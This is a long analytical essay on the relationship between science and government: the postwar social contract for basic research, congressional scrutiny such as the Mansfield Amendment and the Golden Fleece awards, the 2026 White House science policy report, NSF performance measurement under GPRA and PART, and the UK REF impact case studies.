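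Guston thinks these assumptions offered an easy answer to an old problem. Researchers know much more about their work than the officials who pay for it, so officials may pick the wrong people and not notice if they cheat or waste time. Insurers have similar problems, so they send doctors to examine applicants and charge less for buildings with sprinklers. For decades the American government took few such precautions. It trusted scientists to police one another and assumed, following the linear model, that their research would bring benefits.

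### Was there ever a contract?

In *Beyond the Social Contract Myth* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), the philosophers Robert Frodeman and Carl Mitcham deny that anyone ever made such an agreement. They also object to the idea of a contract because it implies two parties with separate goals who owe each other nothing beyond the agreed terms. They argue that scientists are also citizens, with duties that no funding agreement created. A doctor who leaves home on Christmas morning to see a patient is acting on a commitment, and the patient owes the doctor more than a fee. Frodeman and Mitcham would rather ask what science contributes to the common good, including its beauty. They suggest that the sight of the Earth rising over the Moon may have been a more lasting legacy of the Moon landings than any economic benefit.

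Guston describes a tacit understanding, so the lack of a signed agreement does not settle whether a contract existed. The evidence for a tacit understanding is how people behave, and until about 1980 officials mostly left scientists to deal with cheating among themselves, as we would expect under such a contract. The point about duties is better, but appealing to the common good does little to help an official decide whether to audit a laboratory.

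A more practical problem with an unwritten contract is that people can supply their own terms. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for the NSF, says in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026) that the agency's legitimacy has rested since 1950 on a bargain about merit review, in which experts judge proposals. Guston says no prominent consensus supported handing out money that way just after the war, so it cannot have been one of the original terms. The philosopher Heather Douglas, quoted in *Was Science's Social Contract "Just a Myth"?* in Issues in Science and Technology, calls the contract "a useful myth" that corroded relations between science, politics and the public.

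### The Mansfield Amendment

In late 1969 Congress passed a defence bill with a clause, now known as the Mansfield Amendment, that barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Senator Mike Mansfield, its sponsor, objected less to basic research than to universities' dependence on the military. According to Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (1970), he calculated that the Pentagon would spend $311 million on academic basic research that year, against the NSF's $277 million. He wanted Congress to decide whether civilian agencies should take over the work, and said that a smaller total would not be "a national calamity".

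Donald MacArthur, a Pentagon research official, told Physics Today that it was very difficult to connect a project to a military function in one step, "but I could show it in three steps". With enough steps, one can connect almost any research to almost any purpose, so the rule's effect depended on who applied it.

Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research* that the Pentagon had given its reviewers no common guidance. Army field offices disqualified 28 projects that were due to receive 1970 money, and headquarters reinstated 14 of them. The Navy's first reviewers rejected 5 of 200 general physics projects, while its final reviewers rejected 47. The Navy also ended 14 years of support for research on preventing tooth decay, on the grounds that most sailors did not serve for long.

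The armed services disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects, including studies of Riemann surfaces, Riemann spaces and algebraic topology, all branches of pure mathematics. The direct savings were $8.8 million, about 2 percent of that year's research money. The Air Force told Physics Today that it had used the rule mainly to choose where to make budget cuts it had to make anyway. The NSF's budget request for 1971 included extra money to take over good projects the military had dropped. Public support for pure research therefore continued, but the amendment made one of the largest sponsors explain how each project served military purposes.

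### The Golden Fleece and the Golden Goose

In March 1975, Senator William Proxmire began giving Golden Fleece awards to ridicule what he considered wastes of public money. The first went to the NSF for spending $84,000 on a study of why people fall in love, WisPolitics recounts. Most of the later awards concerned mismanagement and local building projects, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *All That's Gold Does Not Glitter*, but those for behavioural research got the most sensational press.

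Some of Senator William Proxmire's Golden Fleece awards, which ridiculed federal spending he considered wasteful, were badly unfair. Proxmire mocked Ronald Hutchinson for studying why monkeys clench their jaws. NASA and the Navy had spent $500,000 on Hutchinson's work because they wanted objective measures of aggression that might help them manage crews confined in space or under the sea. Hutchinson sued, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that taking federal money had made him a public figure, with less protection against libel. Two psychologists whose research on love was also singled out believe the award cost them later grants.

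Proxmire was entitled to ask what taxpayers were getting, and Guston's four assumptions gave them no way to find out. But a funny title is poor evidence of waste. Michael Domjan, who won a Golden Fleece for work on the sexual behaviour of quail, said that almost any psychology experiment could be made to look like a candidate. The awards were useful in one respect, because agencies, which at first responded by giving out as little information as possible, later learned to explain the research they funded.

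In 2012 Representative Jim Cooper responded to ridicule of federal research by launching the Golden Goose Award, which honours odd-sounding projects that turned out to matter. Vanderbilt University's *Weird science* (2012) reports that the first eight winners included four Nobel laureates. A critic writing for the Hoover Institution accused the founders of wrongly inferring that present ridicule of research must be ignorant because some past ridicule had been.

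The larger problem is that the judges choose only from successes. Suppose agencies make 10,000 odd-sounding grants a year and the judges want three winners. They can find three whether one grant in ten pays off or only one in 3,000, so the awards can't show whether the grants as a whole are a good use of money. Proxmire's awards had the opposite bias, since he looked for the silliest examples. The Golden Goose winners do refute the idea that research with a strange title must be worthless, because a single counterexample is enough. Estimating a success rate requires starting from all the grants, as Li, Azoulay and Sampat did with medical research.

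### From trust to monitoring

Scientists had also promised to be honest. In *Assuring the Integrity of Research*, Guston (2009) quotes a government lawyer who asked how the National Institutes of Health used to deal with fraud. Colleagues told him that the director "made a phone call or two", and the culprit "disappeared from the map of science". The lawyer did not know whether this ever happened, but thought it would have been unacceptable.

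Around 1980, committees in both houses of Congress began examining cases of misconduct. Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, assured them that scientists handled the matter in an "effective, democratic, and self-correcting mode". Congress was not convinced and required institutions to adopt procedures for investigating allegations. Under pressure from Representative John Dingell, the NIH then set up an office to oversee those investigations. That office later became the Office of Research Integrity.

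At about the same time, Congress lost faith that research would benefit the public automatically. The economy was doing badly, and legislators suspected that discoveries were not reaching industry. Laws passed in 1980 and 1986 gave universities and researchers more rights over inventions made with federal money, and universities opened offices to license them. Guston dates the end of the social contract to these changes, because the government had begun to check on scientists and to pay them for results.

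That goes a little too far, because the new offices did not choose research projects and scientists still did most of the judging of one another's proposals. The new incentives also applied to only part of science. Guston notes that evaluators came to use patents, licences and royalties as signs of productivity, which are of almost no use for judging a cosmologist's work. He wanted a broader idea of productivity that included social goals without a market price.

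### The Super Collider and the "broader impacts" test

Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993, after its builders had spent about $2 billion and dug some 14 miles of tunnel in Texas. In *Science's new social contract with society* (1999), the British science policy scholar Michael Gibbons wrote that there had been no general public revolt against the machine. One explanation for the cancellation, he wrote, was that particle physicists had been unable or unwilling to persuade other scientists and politicians of its wider benefits.

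Weinberg would have recognised this diagnosis, since he had said thirty years earlier that high-energy physics did little for other sciences. But the project's estimated cost had nearly tripled and the Cold War had ended, so better persuasion might not have saved it. The cancellation shows that the contract, whatever its terms, did not oblige Congress to finish what it had started.

In 1997 the NSF began asking reviewers to judge every proposal on its intellectual merit and its "broader impacts", meaning its potential to benefit society. This resembles Weinberg's division between internal and external criteria, but he was comparing whole fields, and the benefits of a single project are much harder to foresee. A number theorist cannot honestly promise an application, but can promise to train students, visit schools or recruit people from under-represented groups. These may all be worth doing,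 but a scientist could do them alongside quite different research, so they are a weak reason for choosing one research project over another.

### Two proposals for a new contract

In *Entering the Century of the Environment* (1998), Jane Lubchenco, an environmental scientist who later ran the US agency for oceans and weather, proposed that scientists promise to repay public funding by working on the most urgent problems of their time, "in proportion to their importance". She had argued in *Needed*, an essay on the same theme, that the old contract between scientists and the public rested on expectations of winning the Cold War and the space race and conquering diseases. Her new contract put much more weight on environmental damage.

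Jane Lubchenco's rule that scientists should work on problems in proportion to their importance would waste a lot of effort if they took it literally. If one problem were ten times as important as another, the rule would assign it ten times as many people, even if nobody had a promising idea about how to study it. Weinberg avoided this mistake by asking whether a field was ready for progress as well as whether it mattered. The summary of Lubchenco's *Roles & Responsibilities of Scientists* is less demanding. In it, there is still room for curiosity-driven research, and scientists can meet part of their obligation by supporting colleagues who work on society's problems.

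Gibbons asked for a change in how scientists reach their conclusions. Under the old contract, he wrote, they only had to produce reliable knowledge and tell people about it. Now knowledge should also be "socially robust", meaning that it holds up outside the laboratory and that non-specialists have helped to produce it. His main example was genetically modified food. Specialists might have reliable evidence about its health effects, but the public would keep disputing that evidence until researchers considered a wider range of views.

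Participation can help when researchers have overlooked something that farmers or patients know. But people can also agree on something false, so a lack of controversy is a poor substitute for evidence. Gibbons also suggested that every research proposal might include a strategy for identifying its implications, even those that cannot yet be known. A researcher studying genetically modified crops could at least ask the people likely to be affected, but in basic research nobody knows who those people are.

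### The White House's revision of 2026

In July 2026 the White House published a report by Michael Kratsios, the director of its science policy office, and presented it as the successor to Bush's. President Trump had sent Kratsios a letter of questions modelled on Roosevelt's. In *OSTP Vision for Science is a 'Golden Age' for Corporations*, Cole Donovan (2026), a former official in the same office who now works for the advocacy group Stand Up for Science, noted that the report even seemed to imitate Bush's font.

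In *Science: A New Golden Age*, Kratsios (2026) describes an "implicit bargain" under which the government paid for basic research, kept markets open and trusted that technological strength would follow. He thinks the bargain failed because foreign companies profited from American discoveries, including flat-panel displays and lithium-ion batteries. He wants the benefits of research to reach Americans first. His complaint is about who benefited, so it does not show that basic research produced no benefits. By Bush's account, Americans had once profited from European science in the same way.

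Kratsios says the linear model was a simplification even in Bush's time and no longer holds, because fundamental and applied work now continually feed each other. Citing Stokes, he places the transistor and Shannon's information theory in Pasteur's quadrant, although the scientists' motives were more mixed than that suggests. He also defends research driven by pure curiosity, giving the example of Riemann's geometry, which Einstein later needed for general relativity. The armed services disqualified research on Riemann spaces, among other work, in 1970.

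Under the new terms, elected officials set priorities, and scientists design and carry out the research. Kratsios complains that agencies suffer no penalty for funding safe work that changes nothing, whereas bad bets ruin private investors. He wants agencies to build portfolios as investors do, deliberately mixing high and low risks and leaving some room for surprises. Each agency would have a unit that runs experiments on the agency's methods. One such method is the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel dislikes.

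Some of this suits basic research well. If a few successes make up for many failures, a funder should judge its projects as a group and tolerate individual failures. Kratsios also cites a comparison in which scientists with long, flexible grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal money. But the Hughes grants are worth about $10 million over seven years, while a standard NIH grant pays about $250,000 a year, so the extra money may explain part of the difference.

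The comparison with investors fails because funders of basic research don't get the same feedback. An investor eventually learns what a company is worth when someone buys it, but theorems aren't sold, and a funder can see a hundred projects fail without learning whether the programme was good. An agency that punished "underperforming" portfolios after five years would mostly be punishing bad luck, or rewarding fields whose papers are cited quickly. Kratsios mentions philanthropy alongside venture capital, but philanthropy lacks this discipline too, because a foundation with an endowment can make poor grants for decades without going bankrupt.

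In a memorandum on research priorities for the 2028 budget, Kratsios and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies to align their research "where appropriate" with national missions, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union. The missions are AI, quantum computing, fusion power, a return to the Moon and a base there, autonomous robotics and semiconductors.

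This may revive a problem that Kratsios himself describes. He says the broader impacts test began as a reasonable idea but became a distortion, and that the share of new NSF grants focusing on diversity and inclusion rose from under 1 percent to more than a quarter between 2021 and 2024. The exact share depends on what counts as a focus, but he is right that applicants learn to recast good proposals in whatever language reviewers want. They can do the same with fusion or AI. Donovan reports that scientists funded by the Department of Energy already have to justify every project by its connection to the government's main AI programme.

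The NSF responded on 10 September. In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone (2026), who was performing the duties of director, wrote that the agency's core mission had not changed. It would offer more grants of five years or longer, and some researchers could still follow their curiosity "without regard to practical application or ancillary objectives". Where the NSF sets the direction, it promises to "specify the objective, never the method". Bush had wanted institutions to control both subjects and methods. The NSF would keep that principle for curiosity-driven grants, but for the others it would leave only the methods free. How closely it follows Bush therefore depends largely on how it divides its money between the two kinds of grant.

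Critics mostly attacked the administration's wider record. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Eos that the report omits scientific integrity and any protection for independence. Her criticism is only partly fair, since Kratsios discusses unreliable and fraudulent research at length and says accountability should protect scientists' freedom to do their work. But he proposes little to stop officials from interfering. Keivan Stassun, a former member of the National Science Board, said the plan would speed up commercial technology while underinvesting in the fundamental research behind it. Neal Lane, a former NSF director, expected the administration to use the report to justify more cuts.

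### Which terms survive?

The public still pays for basic research, mainly because Congress has insisted on it. In January 2026 Congress rejected the 57 percent cut that the White House wanted for the NSF and provided $8.75 billion, which Widder calculates is almost exactly what the agency received in 2006, adjusted for inflation. The White House's request for 2027 would cut almost as deeply and close the directorate for social and behavioural science, which funds the kind of research Proxmire liked to mock.

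Scientists have never been able to hold Congress to its more generous promises. In 2002 it authorised the NSF's budget to grow from $5.5 billion to $9.8 billion in five years, but an authorisation only permits spending. In the final year, Congress provided $5.9 billion. Widder counts four such plans in twenty years to double the budget, none of which was carried out.

Self-government is in much worse condition. In April 2026 the White House dismissed the entire National Science Board, and the seats were still empty in September. Widder partly blames a 2012 decision to stop requiring Senate confirmation for the board's members, which the research community had accepted without understanding the risk. By September the NSF had also lost about a third of its staff since January 2025 and had gone sixteen months without a permanent director. In June the White House budget office proposed giving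 political appointees the final say over scientific grants.

Kratsios is right that Bush wanted the agency to answer to the President and Congress. But Bush also wanted people who understood research to run the agency, and an empty board cannot run it. Elected officials can also set priorities without giving an appointee a veto over individual grants. For example, they can choose to spend more on fusion without deciding which fusion experiment is best.

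Expert review of proposals continues, and Stone still calls it the gold standard, but its value depends partly on the budget. Kratsios warns that when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten, random disagreement between reviewers begins to obscure real differences in quality. According to Widder, the 2027 request would cut the success rate for NSF proposals from 19 percent to 7 percent, or about one in fourteen.

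Scientists still owe the public honest work, although few people now trust them to enforce this entirely by themselves. They also still owe it benefits, but the White House, like Congress in 1980, no longer assumes that these will arrive without further effort. Even defenders of the contract have changed this term. The contract that Guston described did not require science to demonstrate its value, but Peter Gluckman, a former science adviser to New Zealand's government, writes in *Science must reinforce its social contract* that in return for support, science "demonstrates its value to society".

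## Can a law require basic research to show measurable results?

The *Government Performance and Results Act of 1993* requires nearly every US federal agency to show what it achieves. Congress complained in the Act that waste was undermining public confidence and that legislators had too little information about results to spend money well. Each agency must write a strategic plan covering at least five years and set annual performance goals in "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form". After each year ends, it must publish a report that compares its results with those goals and explains any it missed.

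An agency that pays pensions can do this easily, for example by promising to settle a certain share of claims within a month. The NSF had much more trouble. In its report for 2003, the agency said that results come long after grants and that only experts looking back can judge research. For example, its first report under the Act, for 1999, listed among the year's achievements a Nobel Prize in chemistry won by a researcher the agency had supported for 20 years. The NSF did not expect its 1999 spending to produce reportable results until late 2000 at the earliest, so an annual report on discoveries mostly covers research funded from earlier budgets.

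### Describing success in words

Congress had allowed for activities like basic research. If an agency and the White House budget office agree that a numerical goal is not feasible, the agency may instead describe what a "minimally effective" programme and a "successful" one would look like. The descriptions must be precise enough for an independent judge to tell whether the programme meets them. The agency may also explain why it cannot state a goal in any form.

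The NSF chose to write descriptions of different levels of performance. For 1999, it would count as successful at discovery if its grantees, taken together, made "important discoveries", uncovered new knowledge and techniques, and forged promising links between fields. It would be minimally effective if they produced "a steady stream of outputs of good scientific quality". Committees of outside experts reviewed about 40 percent of its programmes that year and decided which description fitted.

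All 43 committee reports that assessed the discovery goal rated it successful. The NSF counted 152 ratings across the first four outcome goals, and 141 of them were successful. Each of the other 11 concerned a single indicator, such as the participation of under-represented groups.

These results are weak evidence of how well the NSF chose its grants. The agency supports research in almost every science, so it is hard to imagine a year in which none of its grantees discovered anything important. A much worse set of grants would probably have passed too. An independent judge also couldn't tell from the wording how many discoveries are enough, or how important they have to be.

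In 2002 the NSF gave the job of assessing its performance to a single agency-wide outside committee. In 2004 the members unanimously found "significant achievement" on every indicator they considered, and they were unanimous again in 2009. According to the NSF's *Report of the Advisory Committee for GPRA Performance Assessment FY 2009* (2009), the committee relied mainly on "highlights", short accounts of successful projects written by the NSF's own staff. More than half of its 21 members also sat on other NSF advisory committees. The committee met for two days and spent most of that time discussing how to improve future assessments.

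The members clearly knew the method was weak. They recommended using several kinds of evidence over different periods, and a year earlier they had asked for ways to track the people the NSF trained and the long-term effects of its grants. But a committee that mostly reads about successes, like the judges of the Golden Goose Award, can't tell from them how often research succeeds.

### Quality, relevance and leadership

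In *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported hearing two opposite opinions at its workshops. Some people thought agencies should measure the useful results of basic research every year. Others thought this was impossible, and that agencies could only offer something that looked like an answer, such as a list of the year's top 100 discoveries.

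The committee disagreed with both. It thought nobody could measure the practical benefits of basic research annually, and that trying could be harmful. Research on the structure of the atom before the Second World War contributed to today's satellite navigation, but a reviewer looking at one year of that work would have found no sign of that use. The committee wanted panels of experts to ask instead whether the work was good, whether it concerned subjects that mattered to the agency, and whether it was among the best in the world. It called these tests quality, relevance and leadership.

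Quality and relevance closely resemble Weinberg's internal and external criteria. Leadership was a newer idea. The committee argued that a country can use discoveries made elsewhere only if its own scientists work at the forefront of the field, because only they will understand the discoveries quickly enough. It also believed that all three measures were good predictors of eventual usefulness. Quality has some support as a predictor, since patents disproportionately cite the papers that scientists value most. Leadership is harder to defend, because a country can lead the world in a subject that never becomes useful.

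The Academies compared American research with the rest of the world's in mathematics, immunology, and materials science and engineering to find out whether leadership could be measured. *Experiments in International Benchmarking of US Research Fields* (2000) describes the main technique, a "virtual congress". The immunology panel split its field into four parts and each part into four to ten smaller areas. It asked 5 to 15 respected researchers in each area to imagine organising a conference session and name the 5 to 20 speakers, from anywhere in the world, they would most like to invite. A high share of Americans on the lists suggested American leadership. The panels also examined citations, prizes and the speakers at real conferences.

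All three panels concluded that the United States was at least among the world leaders. They also found weaknesses that a count of papers would probably have missed. The country led the world in mathematics but depended heavily on recent immigrants, and its materials research laboratories had much older equipment than their foreign rivals. The NSF separately assessed mathematics with a different panel and reached similar results, a good sign that the method is reliable.

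About half of each panel consisted of American academics judging their own field, which created an obvious risk of bias. The National Academies acknowledged this and recommended including more foreigners. They also thought benchmarking would work best every three to five years, since large fields change too slowly for annual comparisons to detect anything. Benchmarking is therefore poorly suited to a law that requires annual reports.

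An official would also struggle to use the rankings to set a budget. If the United States led in number theory and lagged in immunology, the rankings could equally justify giving more money to number theory to reward its success or to immunology to help it catch up. The Academies worried that politicians would use a finding of leadership as a reason to refuse a field more money, although a leading field may need that money to stay ahead.

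### The budget office's marks

In 2002 President George W. Bush's budget office introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) to produce ratings that could influence spending. It was a questionnaire of about 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions for each federal programme. Half the mark depended on results, and the rest on purpose, planning and management. A programme that scored 85 or more out of 100 was rated "effective". One without acceptable measures could be rated "results not demonstrated", however well it did on other questions.

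One might expect basic research to have done badly, but research programmes did better than any other large category. Norcross and Adamson, in *An Analysis of the Office of Management and Budget's Program Assessment Rating Tool*, compared the ratings published with the 2008 budget:

| Rating | Research and development (115 programmes) | All programmes (973) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 31% | 17% |
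| Moderately effective | 45% | 31% |
| Adequate | 15% | 28% |
| Ineffective | 3% | 3% |
| Results not demonstrated | 6% | 21% |

The budget office at one point rated all thirteen NSF programmes effective. On its final list, it rated ten of eleven effective, and the exception was a programme for school mathematics and science. Norcross and Adamson suggest that research agencies may have been good at measuring their performance, or that the budget office may have rated them leniently because research is hard to measure.

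The budget office seems to have graded the NSF's core research programme leniently. The *Detailed Information on the Fundamental Science and Engineering Research Assessment* shows full marks in three sections and 87 percent for results, or about 93.5 points overall. Each of the programme's three long-term measures was simply the verdict of the NSF's outside committee, which had found "success" on all three every year. The budget office was therefore giving the NSF credit for passing a test it could hardly fail.

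The programme also needed a measure of efficiency. The NSF promised to tell 70 percent of applicants its decision within six months. It had already reached 73 percent the year before the target took effect, yet the budget office accepted its annual targets as "ambitious".

Other agencies had similar difficulties. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the National Academies for help. Their 2008 report, *Evaluating Research Efficiency in EPA*, distinguished two kinds of efficiency. Investment efficiency means choosing the right research and doing it well. Process efficiency means managing it without waste, for example by keeping down the cost of each laboratory test. The Academies found that every efficiency measure the budget office had accepted for research concerned process. They concluded that measures based on ultimate benefits were "neither achievable nor valid", because those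 benefits are delayed, unpredictable and dependent on what other people do. The budget office also refused to let the EPA count publications per employee, though it accepted the same measure from other agencies.

### Did the ratings affect budgets?

John Gilmour and David Lewis compared programmes' scores with the budget office's early proposals and found that presidents tended to request larger increases for programmes with higher total scores. But according to Heinrich (2011), *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?*, they found no such link for the results section alone. Officials may have been rewarding good planning and management because they had so little evidence of results.

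Poor marks may have mattered more. Norcross and Adamson identified 37 rated programmes that the president wanted to close in 2008. None was rated "effective", and 22 (59 percent) were rated "results not demonstrated", compared with 21 percent of all programmes. The administration may have disliked some of these programmes anyway. In 2006 it proposed cutting or closing more than 140 programmes. An official told Government Executive that some of them had fulfilled their mission and others had no grade, but would not estimate how many were on the list because of their scores.

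Congress, which makes the final decision, paid little attention to the scores. Norcross and Adamson found that it gave increases to 48 percent of programmes rated effective and 30 percent of those rated ineffective, but they thought this could mean only that Congress and the president liked some of the same programmes. Heinrich studied 95 health department programmes and found that their scores had no discernible effect on their funding over time. Most of those programmes have little in common with pure mathematics, but the scores probably mattered no more for research, where so many programmes did well.

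### From discoveries to decision times

The Obama administration dropped the tool, and Congress revised the 1993 Act in 2010. Strategic plans now follow presidential terms and cover at least four years (Social Security Administration, 2011). Large agencies choose a few priority goals every two years and report progress each quarter. The Evidence Act, which Congress passed in 2018, requires agencies to plan which questions they will study and to assess their own ability to answer them. The NSF (2022) concluded in its assessment that it had a strong culture of using evidence, but that this culture had developed unevenly across the agency.

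The revised law still lets an agency describe success in words. But the main goals in the NSF's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* don't include a committee's verdict on discovery. One of them measures administrative speed instead. The NSF aims to decide on proposals in an average of six months or less. The average was 5.87 months in 2024 and 6.49 in 2025.

This goal replaced an older one based on the share of proposals decided within 182 days. The NSF says the change will "improve accountability", but it also makes the target easier to meet. Between 2021 and 2024 the agency missed the old target three times out of four, and met it in 2023 only after lowering it from 75 to 70 percent. Its average decision time was below six months in all four years, so it would have met the new target every time.

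An average can also hide long waits. If the NSF decides 60 proposals in four months and 40 in nine months, the average is exactly six months. The agency could lower this average by rejecting weak proposals faster, without helping anyone whose proposal is difficult to judge.

Several of the other goals are also about administration. The NSF aims to hire staff within 80 days and to send at least 18 percent of its research funding to states and territories that usually receive little. Its current priority goal is to simplify its funding announcements and application rules. It also counts the papers, datasets and other products that grantees deposit in its public archive, and in 2025 there were 59,976. Under the 1993 Act, this figure would be an output, which tallies activity, rather than an outcome, which compares results with the programme's purpose.

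### What the laws are good for

Some of these goals are worth having. A researcher who waits nine months for a decision may lose a student or a collaborator, and an agency can decide faster without predicting any discoveries. The NSF also used to report what share of its large construction projects were on budget and on schedule. Its target was 100 percent, but it never did better than 75 percent between 2021 and 2025. Members of Congress can ask sensible questions about that record without scientific expertise.

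The outside reviews sometimes helped too. In 1999, 30 committees gave an opinion on whether the NSF had a good balance of projects, and six said it did not, most often because it took too few risks. The NSF responded by telling its staff to look for high-risk projects. Without a formal review that let committees answer no, this criticism might never have reached the people who could act on it.

Defenders of the 1993 Act can also point out that Congress never required basic research to produce a practical benefit every year. The clause on alternative goals shows that legislators understood the problem. Nearly a decade later, the budget office pressed agencies to measure the efficiency of research by its outcomes.

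The laws' weakness is that agencies largely choose what to report. The NSF has stopped publishing its construction goal, although it will still track the figures internally. It has also dropped a ranking of the best places to work in government, in which it fell from 2nd to 19th among mid-sized agencies in two years. These changes don't prove that the NSF is hiding bad news, because it also dropped several goals it had been meeting, and the government did not run the survey behind the ranking in 2025. But a public record is much less useful if the agency can end it just when people would want to ask questions.

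A more serious danger for basic research is that agencies may begin to favour work whose results are easy to measure. In 1999 the National Academies warned that judging basic research by its short-term relevance would be "extremely destructive to quality work", and that agencies might favour applied research because its results are easier to report. The NSF now counts startups in fields such as AI and biotechnology, and plans to report patents from its grants. Neither figure has a target yet, and there is no good evidence that such counts have changed which proposals are funded. If targets are set, however, a programme in number theory will be able to do almost nothing to help meet them.

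More than thirty years after the Act, the NSF is still working on a general way to measure the effects of its research. It aims to design one, called the NSF Impact Framework, in 2026 and to try it on some of its programmes in 2027. Even a well-designed framework will have trouble showing what would have happened without the grants. Kratsios wants agencies to run experiments on grant-making, which could answer part of that question by comparing different ways of choosing research.

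## Do written case studies capture the impact that numbers miss?

British universities face the same demand for results as the NSF, but they answer it largely in prose. Every seven years or so, expert panels grade their research in the Research Excellence Framework (REF). The UK's four higher education funding bodies use the grades to share out about £2 billion a year, according to guidance from REF 2029 (2025), the team that runs the next round. Universities decide how to spend this block grant, and some of it pays for curiosity-driven research that no outside sponsor has asked for.

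Thirty-four subject panels work under four main panels, which cover medicine and life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social sciences, and the arts and humanities. Most members are academics, but some come from businesses, charities and public bodies that use research. The panels grade a selection of each department's publications and a statement about its research environment. Since 2014 they have also graded impact case studies, which are short accounts, with evidence, of how a piece of research changed something outside universities.

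REF 2029 (2025) explains that the funding bodies added impact to show how public money for research benefits society. Counting patents and licences would have been cheaper, but it would have left out the work of a historian who changed a museum or an economist who changed a law.

### What goes into a case study

In each case study, a university describes the underlying research, citing up to six publications or other outputs. It then explains what changed, who benefited and how the research helped cause the change. It also lists up to ten outside sources that could corroborate its claims, such as a government report or a company that used the work. For the 2029 exercise, the main text can be up to 2,200 words.

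The change must have happened between August 2020 and July 2028, and the research must date from 2008 or later. Staff must have done the research while working at the university that submits the case study, so a professor who moves cannot take the case study to the new university.

Effects on academic knowledge do not count as impact. If a theorem transforms another branch of mathematics, the panel can reward it as a publication but not as impact. If physicists use the theorem and engineers build something from the physics, the mathematicians may claim some of the credit, provided their work made a "distinct and material contribution". Weinberg's scientific merit, the help that one science gives to its neighbours, therefore counts as impact only if it leads to effects outside universities.

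Panels grade each case from one star to four on its significance, meaning how much difference the research made, and its reach, meaning how widely that difference extended. A case that fails the basic requirements is "unclassified". The REF team publishes the share of a department's cases at each grade but not the grade of each case, so outsiders usually cannot tell how a particular case was graded.

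### Would Dirac have passed?

One can still test the rules on a famous piece of basic research. In 1931 Paul Dirac, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, predicted the positron, a particle with the mass of an electron and the opposite charge. Doctors now use positrons in PET scans to help find tumours. They inject a patient with a substance that emits positrons and watch where it collects.

Cambridge could not have submitted this case under the 2029 time limits. Engineers developed PET scanners in the 1970s, about forty years after Dirac's prediction. The longest gap allowed between research and benefit is 20 years and seven months, and only for a benefit at the very end of the period. For a benefit that occurred only in August 2020, the limit is 12 years and seven months.

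The case might have failed even without a time limit. The REF counts a benefit only if it would have been impossible, or much smaller, without the research. Carl Anderson discovered the positron in 1932 while photographing cosmic rays, and he later said that Dirac's theory had played no part. Cambridge could have replied that the theory helped later physicists understand what Anderson had found. But it would then have had to show that the scanner depended on that understanding, and a panel could reasonably have doubted it.

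The time limits affect basic research generally. Under them, universities could have claimed almost no credit for the older non-mission research that the NSF's TRACES study found behind the innovations it examined. But the limits have a purpose. Grants for the next few years should depend on what a department is like now, and a physics department's achievements in 1931 are a poor guide to that.

A pure mathematician can also have an impact by explaining research to the public. The *Review of the 2014 REF impact case studies* by NCCPE, a centre that promotes public engagement by universities, found that nearly half of the cases involved some engagement with the public. Lectures on prime numbers can count if they draw on the department's own research and change what people understand. This gives some recognition to knowledge that people value but never use. However, the panel grades the effect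 on the audience, so a minor theorem explained by a gifted speaker can score higher than a major one that only specialists can follow.

### Scores and costs

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact's share of the overall grade | 20% | 25% |
| Case studies submitted | 6,975 | 6,781 |
| Impact graded four stars | 44% | 50% |
| Impact graded three or four stars | 84% | 87% |
| Total cost of the exercise | £246 million | £471 million |
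| Universities' spending on the impact part | £55 million | £141 million |

Because so many cases get high grades, departments differ mainly in the share of their cases that get four stars ("outstanding" impact) rather than three ("very considerable"). England's main funding formula has paid four times as much for four-star work as for three-star work, and nothing for anything lower. A lot of money therefore depends on a distinction that two sensible readers could easily draw differently.

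Universities spent about £7,900 on each case study in 2014 and £20,800 in 2021, which I calculated by dividing £55 million and £141 million by the number of cases in each year. Some of that increase may not be real, because UKRI's *New Future Research Assessment Programme reports published* warns that a change in method makes the two exercises hard to compare. The £55 million comes from Times Higher Education's *REF 2014* (2015), and the £141 million from a review by the consultancy Technopolis, as Times Higher Education reported. The total costs of the exercises come from Times Higher Education's *Cost of REF doubled to £471 million for 2021 exercise* (2023).

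UKRI also puts the full cost of the 2021 REF at 3 to 4 percent of the money distributed, compared with about 12 percent for competitive project grants. By that standard, the REF is a cheap way to allocate funds. Impact accounted for about 30 percent of the cost and 25 percent of the grade, so it cost slightly more relative to its weight than the rest of the exercise.

### Reading thousands of cases at once

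After the 2014 exercise, King's College London and the company Digital Science examined all 6,679 non-confidential cases for the *Analysis of REF impact*. They used software to group the cases into 60 topics by the words they shared, then read samples closely. By matching fields of research to kinds of impact, they identified 3,709 different pathways.

This is good evidence that case studies record effects that standard measures miss, because no count of patents or licences could have shown such variety. King's College London and Digital Science also hoped to add up the benefits, but had little success because universities had reported money, patients and audiences in too many different ways to combine the figures sensibly. UKRI (2023) published a similar analysis of the 2021 cases. The REF team now strongly encourages universities to report numbers in a standard form.

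Text mining shows what universities claimed, which may differ from what happened. It also does little to explain why panels preferred some cases to others. Bella Reichard and colleagues studied that question in *Writing impact case studies* (2020). Because individual grades are secret, they looked for departments whose cases must all have scored high or all have scored low, which gave them just over 200 cases. They read the cases for common themes and used software to compare the language.

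Eighty-four percent of the high-scoring cases named specific groups that had benefited and gave evidence of how much and how widely, compared with 32 percent of the low-scoring cases. Many of the other low-scoring cases described activities, such as meetings and publicity, without showing that they had changed anything. This difference is reassuring, since panels were supposed to reward significance and reach.

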